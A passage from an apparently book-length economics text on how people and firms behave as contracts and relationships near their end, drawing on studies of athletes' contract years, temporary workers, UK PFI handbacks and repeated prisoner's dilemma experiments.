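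Suppose 300 hitters all have a true average of .450 and always try equally hard. In their contract year, luck lifts a third of them to .510, leaves a third at .450 and drops a third to .390. Clubs give long contracts to all 100 lucky hitters, to 50 of the ordinary ones and to none of the unlucky ones. Luck evens out in the other years:

| Hitters | Year before the contract year | Contract year | Year after |
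|---|---|---|---|
| 150 who get long contracts | .450 | .490 | .450 |
| 150 who do not | .450 | .410 | .450 |
| All 300 | .450 | .450 | .450 |

The hitters with long contracts seem to improve just before signing, and then their performance falls 8%, though nobody's effort has changed. This is regression to the mean, as with the eBay sellers who quit after an unlucky run, except that here the luck before the event is good. But luck in the contract year can't explain a fall below the previous year's level, or an improvement among all players with expiring contracts, signed or not.

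Krautmann compared each player's seasons with that player's own career record. In a reply with the same title as Scoggins's comment, he reports that only 2 of the 110 players performed significantly below their own average after signing, no more than chance would produce. But the test could easily miss moderate slack. Carlton Fisk, another player in his table, averaged .473, and his seasons typically varied by .056. Slackening enough to lose 5% would have lowered his average by only .024. Krautmann also sometimes had just four or five past seasons to compare with.

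Scoggins objected that a player who sits out half the season can keep the same slugging average. He proposed counting total bases instead, because missing games lowers that total.

The choice of measure affects other results too. Krautmann and Donley (2009), in *Shirking in Major League Baseball*, found no shirking when comparing players' expected and actual performance. But when they estimated how much revenue each player brought in, they found that players with multi-year contracts fell short of expectations. That need not mean less effort, because players would also fall short of expectations based on a lucky season.

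Luck is less of a problem in baseball because players become eligible for salary arbitration and free agency (the right to sign with any club) after fixed amounts of service, and a lucky season doesn't move the date much. *Productivity under Large Pay Increases* (2010) uses these dates and finds that players who can expect large pay rises perform better. This fits the prediction, although the players with the most to gain may also be the most talented.

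### Basketball and football

Stiroh (2007), in *Playing for Keeps*, studied National Basketball Association (NBA) players in the 1980s and 1990s. Their performance improved significantly in the year before they signed a multi-year contract and declined afterwards.

White and Sheldon (2014), in *The contract year syndrome in the NBA and MLB*, followed 170 NBA players over three seasons. Their main overall measure was the player efficiency rating, which combines attacking and defensive statistics. It averaged 14.78 in the year before the contract year, 15.41 in the contract year and 14.24 in the year after. The final average was about 4% below the first, and luck in the contract year can't explain that drop. Ageing is also an unlikely cause, since the players' average age was under 27. Some players probably changed teams, though, and needed time to settle in.

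White and Sheldon attribute the final drop to a season spent thinking about money, which they say makes players enjoy the game less and so try less hard once the money is secure. The formula above can explain the drop without any loss of enjoyment, because players were only a year away from their contract year in the first of the three seasons, and many were further than that from the next one after signing.

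In the contract year, players scored more points per minute and made a higher share of their shots, but their rebounds, steals and blocked shots did not improve. The extra effort went into what teams rewarded. Players whose scoring improved got bigger raises, while changes in rebounds and blocked shots had no effect on raises. Players made about as many assists as before, so there is no sign that they became selfish to score more.

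Two studies from 2025 use newer data. Zhu (2025), in *Player performance, salary and survival analysis in the NBA*, collected seven seasons of records, and Owsik and Tan (2025), in *The Contract Year Phenomenon*, tracked 505 players over three. All three basketball studies report the efficiency rating:

| Study | Seasons | Contract year compared with baseline | Year after signing compared with contract year |
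|---|---|---|---|
| White and Sheldon | 2002–03 to 2010–11 | 4.3% higher | 7.6% lower |
| Zhu | 2012–13 to 2018–19 | Higher on several measures | 2.2% lower |
| Owsik and Tan | 2021–22 to 2023–24 | 2.9% lower (not statistically significant) | 4.1% lower |

The studies disagree about whether players improve in the contract year, but all find ratings a few percent lower the year after. Luck could explain part of that drop. Owsik and Tan's result is harder to explain by luck, because ratings after signing were 7% below those from the year before the contract year. However, only about 120 of their 1,102 player-seasons were contract years, all from a single season.

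Owsik and Tan also found no significant effect of contract status in the playoffs, the games that decide the championship. They concluded that players always try hard when they could win a title. That may be true, but their playoff estimate is too imprecise to support it. They estimate that ratings fall by 2.1 points in the playoffs after signing, twice the fall in the regular season, but the true change could be anything from a fall of 8.6 points to a rise of 4.4.

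Zhu found that players with more years left on their contracts did as well as others or better. This doesn't rule out slack among players with secure contracts, because teams give long contracts to players they expect to do well. That selection can hide slack, as it did with the invented mayors. Paulsen, in *New Evidence in the Study of Shirking in Major League Baseball*, calls this the main difficulty in studying slack in baseball.

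The pattern may extend to other sports. Owsik and Tan cite a 2011 study by Bernd Frick, which found that players in the Bundesliga, Germany's top football league, performed significantly better at the end of their contracts.

### Unpaid overtime in Switzerland

Few office workers have a performance statistic like a slugging average, so researchers who study ordinary jobs use rougher measures of effort, such as overtime and absence. *Temporary Contracts and Employee Effort* (Engellandt and Riphahn, 2003; published in *Labour Economics* in 2005) used a Swiss survey with 33,945 yearly observations of full-time workers from 1996 to 2001. Among temporary workers, 27.7% said they regularly or sometimes worked overtime without pay or time off in return, compared with 20.6% of permanent workers.

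Engellandt and Riphahn estimate that a temporary contract makes unpaid overtime 60% more likely, after adjusting for age, education, occupation, industry and other factors. The starting probability for a typical worker in their model is about 6.5%, so the increase is about 4 percentage points.

The type of temporary contract matters more than the average suggests:

| Contract | Share working unpaid overtime |
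|---|---|
| Substitute, project, probationary or agency work | 32.7% |
| Internship | 22.3% |
| Permanent job | 20.6% |
| Seasonal or casual work | 17.6% |
| Public program for the unemployed | 9.0% |

All the temporary jobs have an end date, but temporary workers put in more overtime than permanent staff mainly in the jobs where an employer might keep them on. A fruit picker whose job ends with the harvest has little to gain from an extra hour, and the formula predicts that she won't work it.

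Engellandt and Riphahn checked whether temporary workers might work more overtime because they are more ambitious people. They looked at workers who had recently moved from a temporary to a permanent job. If these workers were unusually ambitious, they should have kept working more overtime than their new colleagues, but any difference was not statistically significant. This also suggests that some of the extra effort disappears once a worker has the permanent job, as it seems to among basketball players.

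However, the measure counts only unpaid overtime, so it misses permanent workers who stay just as late but can insist on time off in return. Temporary workers were not absent significantly less often than permanent ones, but absence was rare, and only 12 temporary workers in the sample had missed work. *Fixed-term contract jobs* (2017), a student thesis based on Dutch data, found more overtime among women on fixed-term contracts but no such effect among men.

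### Absence after probation at an Italian bank

A better test follows the same people past the date their jobs become secure. Ichino and Riphahn (2005), in *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort*, studied 858 people whom a large Italian bank hired between January 1993 and February 1995. The bank could dismiss them at will during their first twelve weeks. After that, a dismissed worker could sue under Italian law and often get the job back with full back pay.

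In *Absenteeism and employment protection*, Ichino and Riphahn (2004) found that workers were absent through illness on 0.68% of working days during probation and 1.50% afterwards. The increase did not depend on season or branch, and absence did not rise gradually with time in the job. Every worker stayed for the full year, so the departure of healthier colleagues can't explain the change.

Ichino and Riphahn explain the rise with a model much like the formula for athletes. Suppose a day off is worth 100 euros to a worker, and losing her job would cost her 20,000. She takes days off until one more would raise her risk of dismissal by half a percentage point, because half a percent of 20,000 is 100. If the law then blocks half of all dismissals, she takes days off until one more would raise the risk by a full point without that protection. If the law blocks all dismissals, the model sets no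 limit on her days off.

Real workers were much more restrained than this. Absence more than doubled, but the increase came to less than two days per person over the remaining 40 weeks of the year. Most workers seem to have gone to work for reasons other than fear of dismissal. Ichino and Riphahn also note that the extra absences may not be a loss, since workers who come in sick during probation can infect their colleagues.

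The pattern is similar in Germany, where public-sector employees are almost impossible to dismiss once they are 40 and have 15 years of service. These employees missed about 5.8% of working days, compared with 4.2% in the private sector, after adjustments for age, health and other factors. This is weaker evidence than the bank study because it compares different people rather than the same people over time.

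### The day of the decision

The Italian bank workers behaved slightly worse as their horizon grew from twelve weeks to a whole career. A longer horizon can improve behavior only to the extent that a person's future depends on what she does now. After probation the workers could expect many more years at the bank, and a few days at home could hardly change that.

Suppose two temporary workers have contracts that end on 30 June. The first will hear in mid-May whether the firm will keep her, and the second already knows there is no vacancy. Until mid-May, the approaching end of the contract gives only the first worker a reason to work late. If the firm turns her down, her last period begins that day, six weeks before she leaves. If it hires her permanently, she also has less reason to work late, because she already has the job.

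The date when a person's conduct stops affecting their future predicts behavior better than the date their contract ends. A worker whose next employer will call the firm for a reference may still have a reason to behave well as her contract ends. So may a contractor who hopes to win the next contract, if the client considers past work when choosing.

What people expect after a contract ends also affects which tasks they work on. Near the end of a contract, basketball players improved their scoring but not their rebounds, and executives cut investment when current results mattered most for keeping their jobs. A firm that wants careful records from its temporary staff has to check those records before it decides whom to keep.

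## Contractors near expiry and assets due to be handed back

Suppose a company runs a town's swimming pool under a ten-year contract with the council. The contract can fix the opening hours and the water temperature, but it can't spell out how quickly staff should deal with a blocked shower or how patient they should be with a nervous beginner. While the company hopes to win the next contract, it has a reason to do these things well. Once it knows it is leaving, it has less reason to do so, and the service may get worse.

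The company also maintains the roof, but in its last few years it may skip a worthwhile repair because, as at the pumping station, most of the benefit would go to the next operator. A neglected roof may not leak until the company has gone, whereas swimmers notice a blocked shower the same day. A company that badly wants the next contract might therefore keep the showers spotless in its final year and still neglect the roof.

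### Road builders in California

Builders who win road contracts often subcontract part of the work. Suppose one hires a firm to put up the guardrails. Halfway through the job, the firm demands an extra $30,000 to finish on time, knowing that replacing it would cost her $40,000. A court couldn't easily tell whether the firm was working slowly on purpose, so suing wouldn't help much, but she can stop hiring it. If the firm expects to make $10,000 on each later job with her and expects five more, worth $50,000 in total, it does better not to make the demand. If it expects only two more, worth $20,000, it does better to take the $30,000.

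The builder can foresee this when she sets her price. In California she must name her larger subcontractors in her bid, and she should bid higher if they have little future work with her to lose. Gil and Marion (2009) tested this in *The Role of Repeated Interactions, Self-Enforcing Agreements and Relational [Sub]Contracting*, using 26,125 bids from 1,735 firms on 5,120 road contracts that Caltrans, the state's transport department, auctioned between May 1996 and October 2005.

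For each bid, they counted how often the builder had already won jobs with the same subcontractors and how many contracts Caltrans would auction in the same district over the following year. They used the number of upcoming contracts to measure future work because it depends on what the roads need and has little to do with how well two firms work together. Counting the later jobs that the same firms did together could have been misleading, because firms that work well together tend both to bid low and to stay together, which would look like an effect of future work.

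Builders who had worked with their subcontractors before bid less, but mainly where more work was coming. Gil and Marion's estimates imply that if Caltrans will auction 45 contracts in the district over the next year, which is roughly the average, a builder who has used her subcontractors seven times before bids about 2.6% less than one who has never used them. That is about $80,000 on the average bid of $3.1 million. If Caltrans will auction none, the difference is about 1% and could be due to chance.

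Contracts one to two years ahead did not strengthen the effect. Firms probably know little about projects that far off. The result also weakens the rival explanation that builders in busy districts bid lower for some unmeasured reason, because a busy district would probably stay busy for more than a year.

Gil and Marion found a similar pattern in whether firms bid. Among the twenty firms that bid most often, past dealings with a district's subcontractors made a firm more likely to bid there when plenty of work was coming, and slightly less likely when none was. Builders also preferred subcontractors they knew, and this preference grew with the number of upcoming contracts but not with their dollar value.

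These results, published in 2013, measure what future work is worth to the firms, not the quality of work near the end of a relationship. Gil and Marion had no records of subcontractors who worked slowly or demanded more money, so they inferred the risk of such conduct from prices. Their data also leave out city and county contracts, though cities and counties together spent nearly as much on highway construction as the state. Two firms with no state work ahead may still have expected to work together again on a county job, so the true effect of having no future work together may be larger than the estimate.

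If the interpretation is right, a short horizon costs money even when nobody misbehaves. In Klein and Leffler's theory, buyers who know a firm is closing pay only what a low-quality product is worth. The California builders seem to protect themselves similarly by raising their bids, so the state pays more for its roads.

### Service before a renewal decision

A contractor that can win the next contract is in the same position as a temporary worker whose employer hasn't yet decided whom to keep. Iossa and Rey (2009) modelled this case in *Building Reputation for Contract Renewal*. They assume that technology changes, so a client learns more about a contractor's prospects from last year's results than from results eight years ago. A good final year therefore helps the contractor most, so effort rises as the renewal date approaches.

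Some of that effort has little lasting use. In an early version of their model, Iossa and Rey found that productive investment is higher early in the contract and that "window-dressing" crowds it out later. The pool company would repair the roof in year three of the contract, when better results in later years could still help it, and repaint the changing rooms in year ten.

Iossa and Rey's advice on contract length is less settled. In the 2009 version, frequent renewals improve performance if investment is relatively cheap, and longer contracts increase effort if it is not. In a later version, long contracts may strengthen a contractor's concern for its reputation, and short ones may be best where investments have lasting effects. They point out that this contradicts the common view. *New and Revised Results for 'Building Reputation for Contract Renewal'*, by Kummer, Meusel and colleagues,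 has since corrected some errors in the published article.

Iossa and Rey also cite some empirical studies in which performance improved as renewal approached. This matches the evidence on athletes and temporary workers, but these contractors could still win renewal. Evidence on daily service from contractors who know they are leaving is much weaker and consists mostly of individual complaints.

The claim that outgoing contractors let daily service slip is plausible but poorly supported. Newbury College in England, for example, has a 25-year contract for its campus that ends in July 2027. According to *Newbury's PFI quadrupled build cost of campus* (Mellor, 2026), the college's managers complained in 2023 of "unacceptable" security, landscaping and cleaning. But the contract then had four years left, and the college and its contractor seem to have resolved the problems. A useful study would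 compare one measure, such as cancelled bus journeys, month by month between operators that had lost their next contract and operators that had kept it.

### Schools, hospitals and roads in the United Kingdom

There is more evidence about buildings and roads, because somebody inspects them when they change hands. From the 1990s, under the private finance initiative (PFI), British public bodies paid private companies to finance, build and maintain schools, hospitals, prisons and roads, usually for 25 to 30 years. Most of these contracts end with a handback, in which the asset goes to the public body.

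Investors set up a separate company for each project, and it does nothing else. The National Audit Office's *Managing PFI assets and services as contracts end* (2020) explains that any money the company saves on maintenance in the final years can go to its investors. After the contract expires, the company pays out its remaining cash and closes, so the public body may have nobody left to sue. The end of the contract is therefore close to a pure last period for the company.

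The investors also have little reason to be generous for the sake of future contracts. The government stopped signing PFI contracts in 2018, so a good handback cannot win them another. The ten largest investors own more than half of the existing contracts, which gives them some reputation to protect. But owning many contracts may equally make them fight harder over repairs, since a concession on one school could cost them money on others. Most public bodies lack comparable experience, as 182 of the 328 with PFI contracts have only one and will go through a handback once.

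The National Audit Office asked about 107 English contracts that had expired or soon would, and received 75 answers. Four of the nine public bodies that had already taken over their assets were dissatisfied with the condition. This is the best-known figure on the subject, but it is weak evidence that companies neglect assets near expiry. Even if the nine were a random sample, the true share of dissatisfied owners could be anywhere from about 14% to 79%. They also came from some of the oldest contracts, which tend to be the vaguest. A dissatisfied council may have received a building that the company neglected only in its last years, one that it neglected for 25 years, or one that met the agreed condition but not the council's hopes. The survey also didn't compare these buildings with similar ones that public bodies had maintained themselves.

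The survey is better evidence of how little the owners knew. About 30% of respondents did not monitor what the company spent on maintenance each year, and half kept no register of the assets. Around a quarter said that their contract had no terms on how, or in what condition, the assets should be returned. At one school, the company refused to let the authority's surveyors into key areas. In another case, a survey found that unqualified people had been doing the maintenance, and the two sides entered a formal dispute. An owner who discovers neglect only after the handback can't tell when it began and can't do much about it.

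### Stoke-on-Trent and other handbacks since 2020

The largest school contract of this kind in England covered 88 schools in Stoke-on-Trent and expired on 25 October 2025. Relations broke down long before then. BBC News' *Schools describe 'astronomical' bills as 25-year repair contract breaks down* reports that 42 of the schools were withholding payments, and that the city council had threatened 35 of those with legal action. Schools Week's *PFI disputes erupt as contracts near expiry dates* reports that the two sides were in dispute over almost 3,000 problems with the buildings months before the contract ended.

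In May 2025 the council signed an extra agreement that gave the company, Transform Schools (Stoke), more time to finish the repairs. The council also offered up to £3.5 million towards costs that inflation had added since the surveys. According to Schools Week's *Councils ill prepared for end of PFI deals*, the council told reporters that the agreement had avoided a long and expensive formal dispute.

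A week before the contract ended, Stoke-on-Trent City Council's *The work goes on* (2025) reported that £16.6 million of the £23.6 million in school repairs identified by surveyors had been finished. Another £2.1 million of work was awaiting checks, which left about £4.9 million undone. BBC News' *School repairs left unfinished as firm behind huge PFI contract goes into liquidation* later reported that the PFI company was going into creditors' voluntary liquidation, a procedure for companies that cannot pay their debts. Chantler-Hicks's *PFI firm in school repairs row plans to dissolve* describes a dispute between the company and the council over who should pay for the remaining repairs. Stoke Nub News reports that the council has since planned £14.8 million of school repairs, including jobs that the company had disputed.

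The Stoke case shows how hard it is for an owner to recover money from a company that is about to disappear, but it is weaker evidence that the approaching end made the company behave worse. Stoke Nub News reports that schools had struggled to get basic repairs done long before the collapse, so some of the neglect was probably years old. The company also finished at least 70% of the surveyed work by value before the contract expired, a large share for a firm that was supposedly free to walk away. It may have been unable to pay for the rest, partly because so many schools had stopped paying.

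Most other handbacks have attracted less attention. Grant Thornton's *Moving the PPP conversation from contract expiry to new endeavours* notes that the government expected ten contracts to expire in 2025, and that only one or two drew negative headlines. The consultancy concludes that the vast majority went well. But a lack of bad press is weak evidence that the assets were in good condition, because problems such as damp in a clinic rarely make the news and defects may take years to appear.

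Roads seem to have gone more smoothly. National Highways, the company that runs England's main roads, signed eight long contracts in the 1990s that end in 2026 and 2027. Four had ended by March 2026, according to the *Annual assessment of National Highways' performance* by ORR, the rail and road regulator. Proximo's *UK's National Highways takes back A1(M) concession* (2026) reports that one of the roads was a stretch of the A1(M) that a private group had run since 1996.

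On another of these roads, the operator appears to have spent more near the end of its contract. Balfour Beatty's *Driving asset renewal across the M1–A1* describes a program to replace bridge joints, lighting, signs and drainage so that National Highways receives a reliable road. This is the contractor's own account, and some of the work could be repairs it had postponed. Still, a simple last-period theory predicts that spending would fall near the end. The most likely reason for the increase is that the contract requires the operator to return the road in a certain condition.

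### Farmland, fish and leased cars

The same problem arises whenever someone uses an asset for a limited time. Manure improves soil for several seasons, so a tenant who may have to leave after the harvest has a reason to spread less, and the landlord can hardly check how much was spread. Hanan Jacoby and Ghazala Mansuri (2008), in *Land Tenancy and Non-Contractible Investment in Rural Pakistan*, found that farmers invested less in leased plots than in plots they owned, and that tenants with more secure leases invested more. Some landlords may offer secure leases only on their best land, which could exaggerate the effect of security. The finding also doesn't show what tenants do as a fixed date approaches, because it concerns the general risk of losing the land.

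The effect of a contract's expiry is easier to calculate for a fishery. Suppose a cooperative has the sole right to fish a bay for ten years. The bay holds 1,000 tonnes of fish at the start of each year, and the stock grows by 10% over the year, so a permanent owner could catch 100 tonnes every year without shrinking the stock. A cooperative that must leave after the tenth year does best to catch all 1,100 tonnes that year.

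Now suppose that the government may renew the right for another ten years, but only if 1,000 tonnes of fish remain. To qualify, the cooperative has to give up catching those 1,000 tonnes now. If the right is renewed, it can catch 100 tonnes a year for the next ten years and then empty the bay. At a discount rate of 5% a year, that is worth about 1,390 tonnes today. The cooperative therefore does better to leave the fish only if the chance of renewal is above roughly 72%.

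*Natural Resource Use with Limited-Tenure Property Rights* (Costello and Kaffine, 2008) models a temporary harvesting right that the government renews with some known probability, and only if enough of the stock remains. The paper shows that such a right can lead its holder to harvest as a permanent owner would. The renewal rule depends on an accurate count of the fish and on the holder believing that the government will keep its word.

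Car leases deal with the problem more simply. A driver who will return a car after three years has little reason to protect its engine for the next owner, so leasing companies usually set a mileage limit and charge for dents and worn tyres. This works because an inspector can check a car quickly and dealers know how much a dent takes off the price. It doesn't work for hidden damage, such as the wear from driving hard with a cold engine, and a hospital has far more places to hide neglect than a car does.

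### Inspections and money held back

An owner who wants a building back in good condition has to find out what is wrong while the company can still fix it. More than three-quarters of the contracts in the National Audit Office's survey provided for an inspection before expiry, but about a third of respondents expected the final inspection to fall in the last twelve months of the contract. In one contract, a formal dispute would take at least ten months. If the surveyor reported a year before the end and the company disputed the findings straight away, at most two months would be left for repairs.

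The choice of surveyor also matters. One authority used its own surveyor, as its contract allowed, and the company disputed the findings. The authority later thought a jointly appointed surveyor would have made a dispute less likely.

An inspection achieves little unless the company loses something by ignoring it. Some contracts therefore let the owner put part of its payments into a retention fund in the final years. If the company completes the repairs, it gets the money, and if it doesn't, the owner spends the money on the repairs. The size of the fund decides whether this works. Suppose a school roof needs repairs that would cost £500,000 now, or £650,000 after the handback, because more rain will have got in:

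| Money held back | Company's cheaper choice | Company saves | Owner pays | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Skip the repair | £500,000 | £650,000 | £150,000 |
| £300,000 | Skip the repair | £200,000 | £350,000 | £150,000 |
| £550,000 | Repair the roof | – | – | None |

A fund of £300,000 reduces the owner's bill but doesn't get the roof repaired any sooner. In theory the owner can claim the remaining £350,000 as a debt, but the company may have closed by then. Skipping the repair counts as horizon opportunism here because the delay adds £150,000 to the cost.

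Retention funds that are too small seem to be common. Of the 59 respondents whose assets would return to them, 28 had the right to set up a retention fund. Ten of the 28 expected it to fall short and seven didn't know. Another 21 had no such right, and their main remedy was to withhold part of the regular payment. One contract manager explained that they couldn't do even this for unfinished repairs, because the contract allowed deductions only for poor performance or unusable rooms. As long as a school with a failing roof stayed open, the authority had to pay in full.

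A performance bond goes further, because it keeps money at risk after the contract ends. It compensates the owner if the company fails to do the repairs. The National Audit Office found only one in use. Its size depends on a survey two years before expiry, and it lasts until five years after expiry, so it also covers defects that appear once the company has gone. The company bore the cost of that bond, but elsewhere the cost would probably be added to the yearly payment, so owners would be paying for their own protection. Five years is a long time for a boiler, but defects in a bridge may take longer to appear.

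Protecting against a poor handback is expensive even when nothing goes wrong. Mellor reports that Newbury College will have spent about £1 million over five years on facilities managers, building surveyors and lawyers before it takes over a campus that cost £10 million to build.

### Standards, early tenders and payments for unexpired value

The inspector also needs a standard to measure the asset against. *Gearing up for PFI contract expiry* (2026), by the law firm Browne Jacobson, attributes many current disputes to contracts that describe the required condition vaguely or not at all. The firm has an interest in such disputes, but the National Audit Office's survey supports its claim.

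Owners can sometimes repair a vague contract before it expires. The eight road contracts required some parts of each road to have a certain remaining life at handback, but didn't specify how to calculate it. Highways England (now National Highways) worked out a method at its own expense and produced a memorandum for the companies to sign. It also started early. According to National Highways (2026), it decided in 2018, about eight years before the first contracts ended, that it needed outside help with the joint inspections. Defects may still appear after handback, and the roads regulator asked consultants to check, among other things, whether National Highways has budgeted enough for them (CEPA, *Updated advice on the cost and impact of DBFO handback*, 2026).

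A numerical standard also gives the company little reason to exceed it. If the contract requires street lights to have five years of life left at handback, the company has a reason to install lights that will last five years and a month beyond that date, even if lights that last twenty years cost only a little more.

Putting the next contract out to tender before the current one ends can encourage the operator to keep performing well, because it wants to win again. The project company will close, but its maintenance firm may well bid for the next contract. About half of the owners in the survey expected to put the service out to tender. If the council chooses a new pool operator two years early, a current operator that loses has two years in which to neglect the pool with no new contract at stake. If the council waits until the final month, the new operator has no time to prepare.

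Owners who start late may have to keep the old operator. Transport for London began talks with one company two years before expiry, as the contract specified, but needed at least three years to work out a replacement. It ended up negotiating a short contract with the existing partner. Under another contract, the authority would owe the outgoing company £1 million if it hired a new provider, which protects the company from the competition that was supposed to discipline it.

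An owner can also pay the outgoing operator for the value its work will have after the contract ends. Suppose the pool company has two years left on its contract and spends £100,000 replacing the boiler with one that will last ten years. If the council pays £80,000 for the remaining eight years, the company pays only for the two years it uses and has no reason to put off the work. Like a bond, this extends the company's stake beyond its last day, but it does so by rewarding good maintenance rather than punishing neglect.

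*Beyond PFI*, by Meakin and Badham, who advise public bodies on property, describes contracts that let the authority buy the building at the end. Many early ones define the price only as "market value", without specifying whether a school, for example, should be valued as a school or as land for housing. These contracts often don't require a final inspection either, so an authority could pay the price of a sound building for one with damp.

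A company that keeps its building when the contract ends has a reason to maintain it, since it can let or sell it afterwards. But the public body gives up the building, which can be expensive. Under one housing contract, the company kept the homes. The authority still needed them and had few alternatives in that location, so it bought them at market value for tens of millions of pounds.

Payments for remaining value can also tempt the company to spend too much. If the council always refunds 80% of the cost of a new boiler, the company may replace one that would have lasted another six years. The council therefore needs the right to refuse work, and somebody who knows enough about boilers to judge when to use it.

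## Known and uncertain end dates

A company that runs a swimming pool under a ten-year contract knows when the contract ends. Many relationships have no set end date. A regular customer moves away or a supplier goes bankrupt, and often neither side expected it. In theory, this uncertainty can keep both sides honest if they are likely enough to deal with each other again.

### How likely another round has to be

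In the ten-round game, a lone defector earns 5 points (T), mutual cooperation earns each player 3 (R), and mutual defection earns each player 1 (P). Suppose the payoffs stay the same but the number of rounds is no longer fixed. After every round there is the same chance p of another, called the continuation probability. The lamp seller's partner cooperates until she defects, and then he defects in every later round.

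If she always cooperates, she gets R now, R with probability p in the next round, R with probability p² in the round after that, and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − p). If she defects now, she gets T once and P in every later round that takes place, or T + pP/(1 − p). Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − p) ≥ T + pP/(1 − p)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p and rearranging gives

p ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

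With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, so the chance of another round must be at least one half. By defecting, she gains 2 points now and loses 2 in each later round, so she gains nothing overall if she expects at least one more round on average. When p is one half, she expects exactly one. A bigger temptation raises the threshold. If a lone defector got 9 points instead of 5, p would have to be at least 6/8, which means three more rounds on average.

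Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each player expects the other to defect whatever happens, both will defect, however likely the next round is. Below the threshold, players who care only about their points can't keep up steady cooperation, because even permanent defection, the worst punishment either can inflict, is too weak to deter defection.

### When everybody knows a latest date

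In theory, uncertainty about the end doesn't sustain cooperation if everybody knows a date by which the relationship must be over. Suppose there is a 90% chance of another round after each of the first nine, but no chance of an eleventh. Both players would defect in round ten, so in round nine the chance of reaching it adds 0.9 to every payoff, instead of the 1 that a certain tenth round would add, and defection is still the better choice. Backward induction extends this to every earlier round, so both players defect from the start, although they could expect to play about 6.5 rounds. Without the upper limit, the same 90% chance would be far above the 50% needed to sustain cooperation.

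The limit has this effect only if it is common knowledge. *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) describes a design that removes this common knowledge. Each player gets a number, which is either the true number of rounds or five fewer. Suppose the true number is 20. The player who sees 15 knows that the game lasts 15 or 20 rounds, and the player who sees 20 knows that it lasts 20 or 25. Both can therefore be sure that it ends by round 25. But the first player has to consider that the second may think 25 rounds are possible, and may also think that the first considers 30 possible, and so on, so there is no round from which both can start counting back.

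Even a shared limit does much less damage if the partner doesn't reason backward. Suppose he trusts the lamp seller until she cheats, and the game is equally likely to end after any of the ten rounds. In each round she can cheat or wait one more round, and waiting is better when the chance of another round is above one half, the same threshold as before. The chance is above one half through round eight and exactly one half in round nine. If she waits when the two choices are equal, she cheats only in round ten, and nine games in ten end before then. If the game were known to end after round ten, she would cheat in every game.

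### When somebody announces the end

An announcement replaces the chance of another round with a date, and the reasoning back from the last round can start. The table shows what two players would earn in theory if their relationship turned out to last ten rounds, and if another round had seemed likely enough until they heard the news:

| Who knows the end | One player's total | The other's total | Together |
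|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, until it is over | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| One player, who defects in round ten | 32 | 27 | 59 |
| Both, from the start of round eight | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| Both, from the start of round one | 10 | 10 | 20 |

With three rounds' notice, each player loses 6 points, because both start defecting in round eight. They can still cooperate in the first seven rounds, even if they know that they will always get notice. After the announcement they will earn 1 point a round however they behaved earlier, so the condition for cooperation applies to the chance of another round before the announcement.

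Real people don't stop cooperating entirely on the day they learn the end date. Airbnb hosts in Los Angeles let their service slip after the city announced a dated rule, but perhaps only slightly. Still, the table shows why someone who wants good conduct to last might prefer not to disclose the date. When only one side knows it, the uninformed side bears the risk, losing 3 points while the combined total hardly falls.

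### Stopping rules in the laboratory

When a game ends at random, players can usually expect it to be long, and they may cooperate more for that reason alone. Pedro Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, separated the effect of a random end from the effect of expected length. He had 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, play prisoner's dilemmas by computer for money, and no two of them met in more than one game. In half of the sessions, a participant rolled a four-sided die in public after each round to decide whether the game went on. The chance of another round was zero, one half or three quarters, so games lasted one, two or four rounds on average. In the other sessions, games lasted exactly one, two or four rounds, and the players knew the number in advance.

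The table gives the share of players who cooperated in the games with an expected length of four rounds, leaving out the first three games of each kind, in which players were still learning:

| Round | Random end | Fixed end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 2 | 40.8% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 38.8% | 19.0% |
| 4 | 34.6% | 10.6% |

About 10% of players cooperated in single-round games, similar to the rate in the last round of a fixed game. The gap between fixed and random games in round one is harder to explain without the shadow of the future, because at that point both groups could expect the same number of rounds. Players generally did not overestimate how long the random games would last. In a separate test, 92.7% of students guessed the length correctly or too low.

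Dal Bó also tested the threshold with two sets of payoffs. Both gave 100 points to a lone defector. The first gave 65 for mutual cooperation and 35 for mutual defection, which puts the threshold at 35/65, or 0.54. The second gave 75 and 45, which puts it at 25/55, or 0.45. At a continuation probability of one half, which lies between the two thresholds, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds under the first set and 19% under the second. Cooperation pays a little better in the second set, but that can't fully explain the difference, since the second set produced no more cooperation in single-round games and only slightly more at a continuation probability of three quarters.

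Fewer than half of the players cooperated even where the payoffs and the chance of another round could easily support cooperation. When the chance of another round was one half, 38% cooperated if they had just played games with a higher chance, compared with 15% if they had just played single-round games. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had each person play between 23 and 77 games. Where the payoffs and the chance of another round could not support cooperation, it fell to low levels as people gained experience. An earlier version of the paper also reports that experienced players often failed to cooperate even where they could have.

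*The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma* (Normann and Wallace, 2012) reports a much weaker effect. It compared a known end, an unknown end, and random ends with a high and a low continuation probability. Cooperation was possible in theory with the high probability but not with the low one. According to the 2011 version, average cooperation did not differ significantly between the stopping rules or between the two probabilities. The rules may have affected how cooperation changed over time and near the end. People did cooperate more when they could expect a longer game.

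Normann and Wallace suspect that people need to play the whole game several times before a fixed end affects them as theory predicts. Dal Bó's data partly support this. When games had an expected length of four rounds, 40% of choices in the first game were cooperative with a random end and 32% with a fixed one. In the second and third games, players with a fixed end cooperated slightly more. By the tenth game, cooperation was 46% with a random end and 21% with a fixed one. A chief executive retires once and a shopkeeper may close only one shop, so the early games are probably a better guide to their behavior. The difference between a fixed and an uncertain end may therefore be smaller in real life than in Dal Bó's averages.

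### Terms of office drawn by lot

Two lotteries in the Argentine Congress randomly assigned members terms of different lengths. When the country returned to democracy in 1983, voters elected all 254 members of the lower house at once. Members normally serve four years, with half the seats up for election every two years, so half of the first group had to leave after two years. A public draw on 20 January 1984 decided which half. The Senate held a similar draw in 2001 for terms of two, four or six years. Ernesto Dal Bó and Rossi compared the groups over the first two years, when all of them were serving together.

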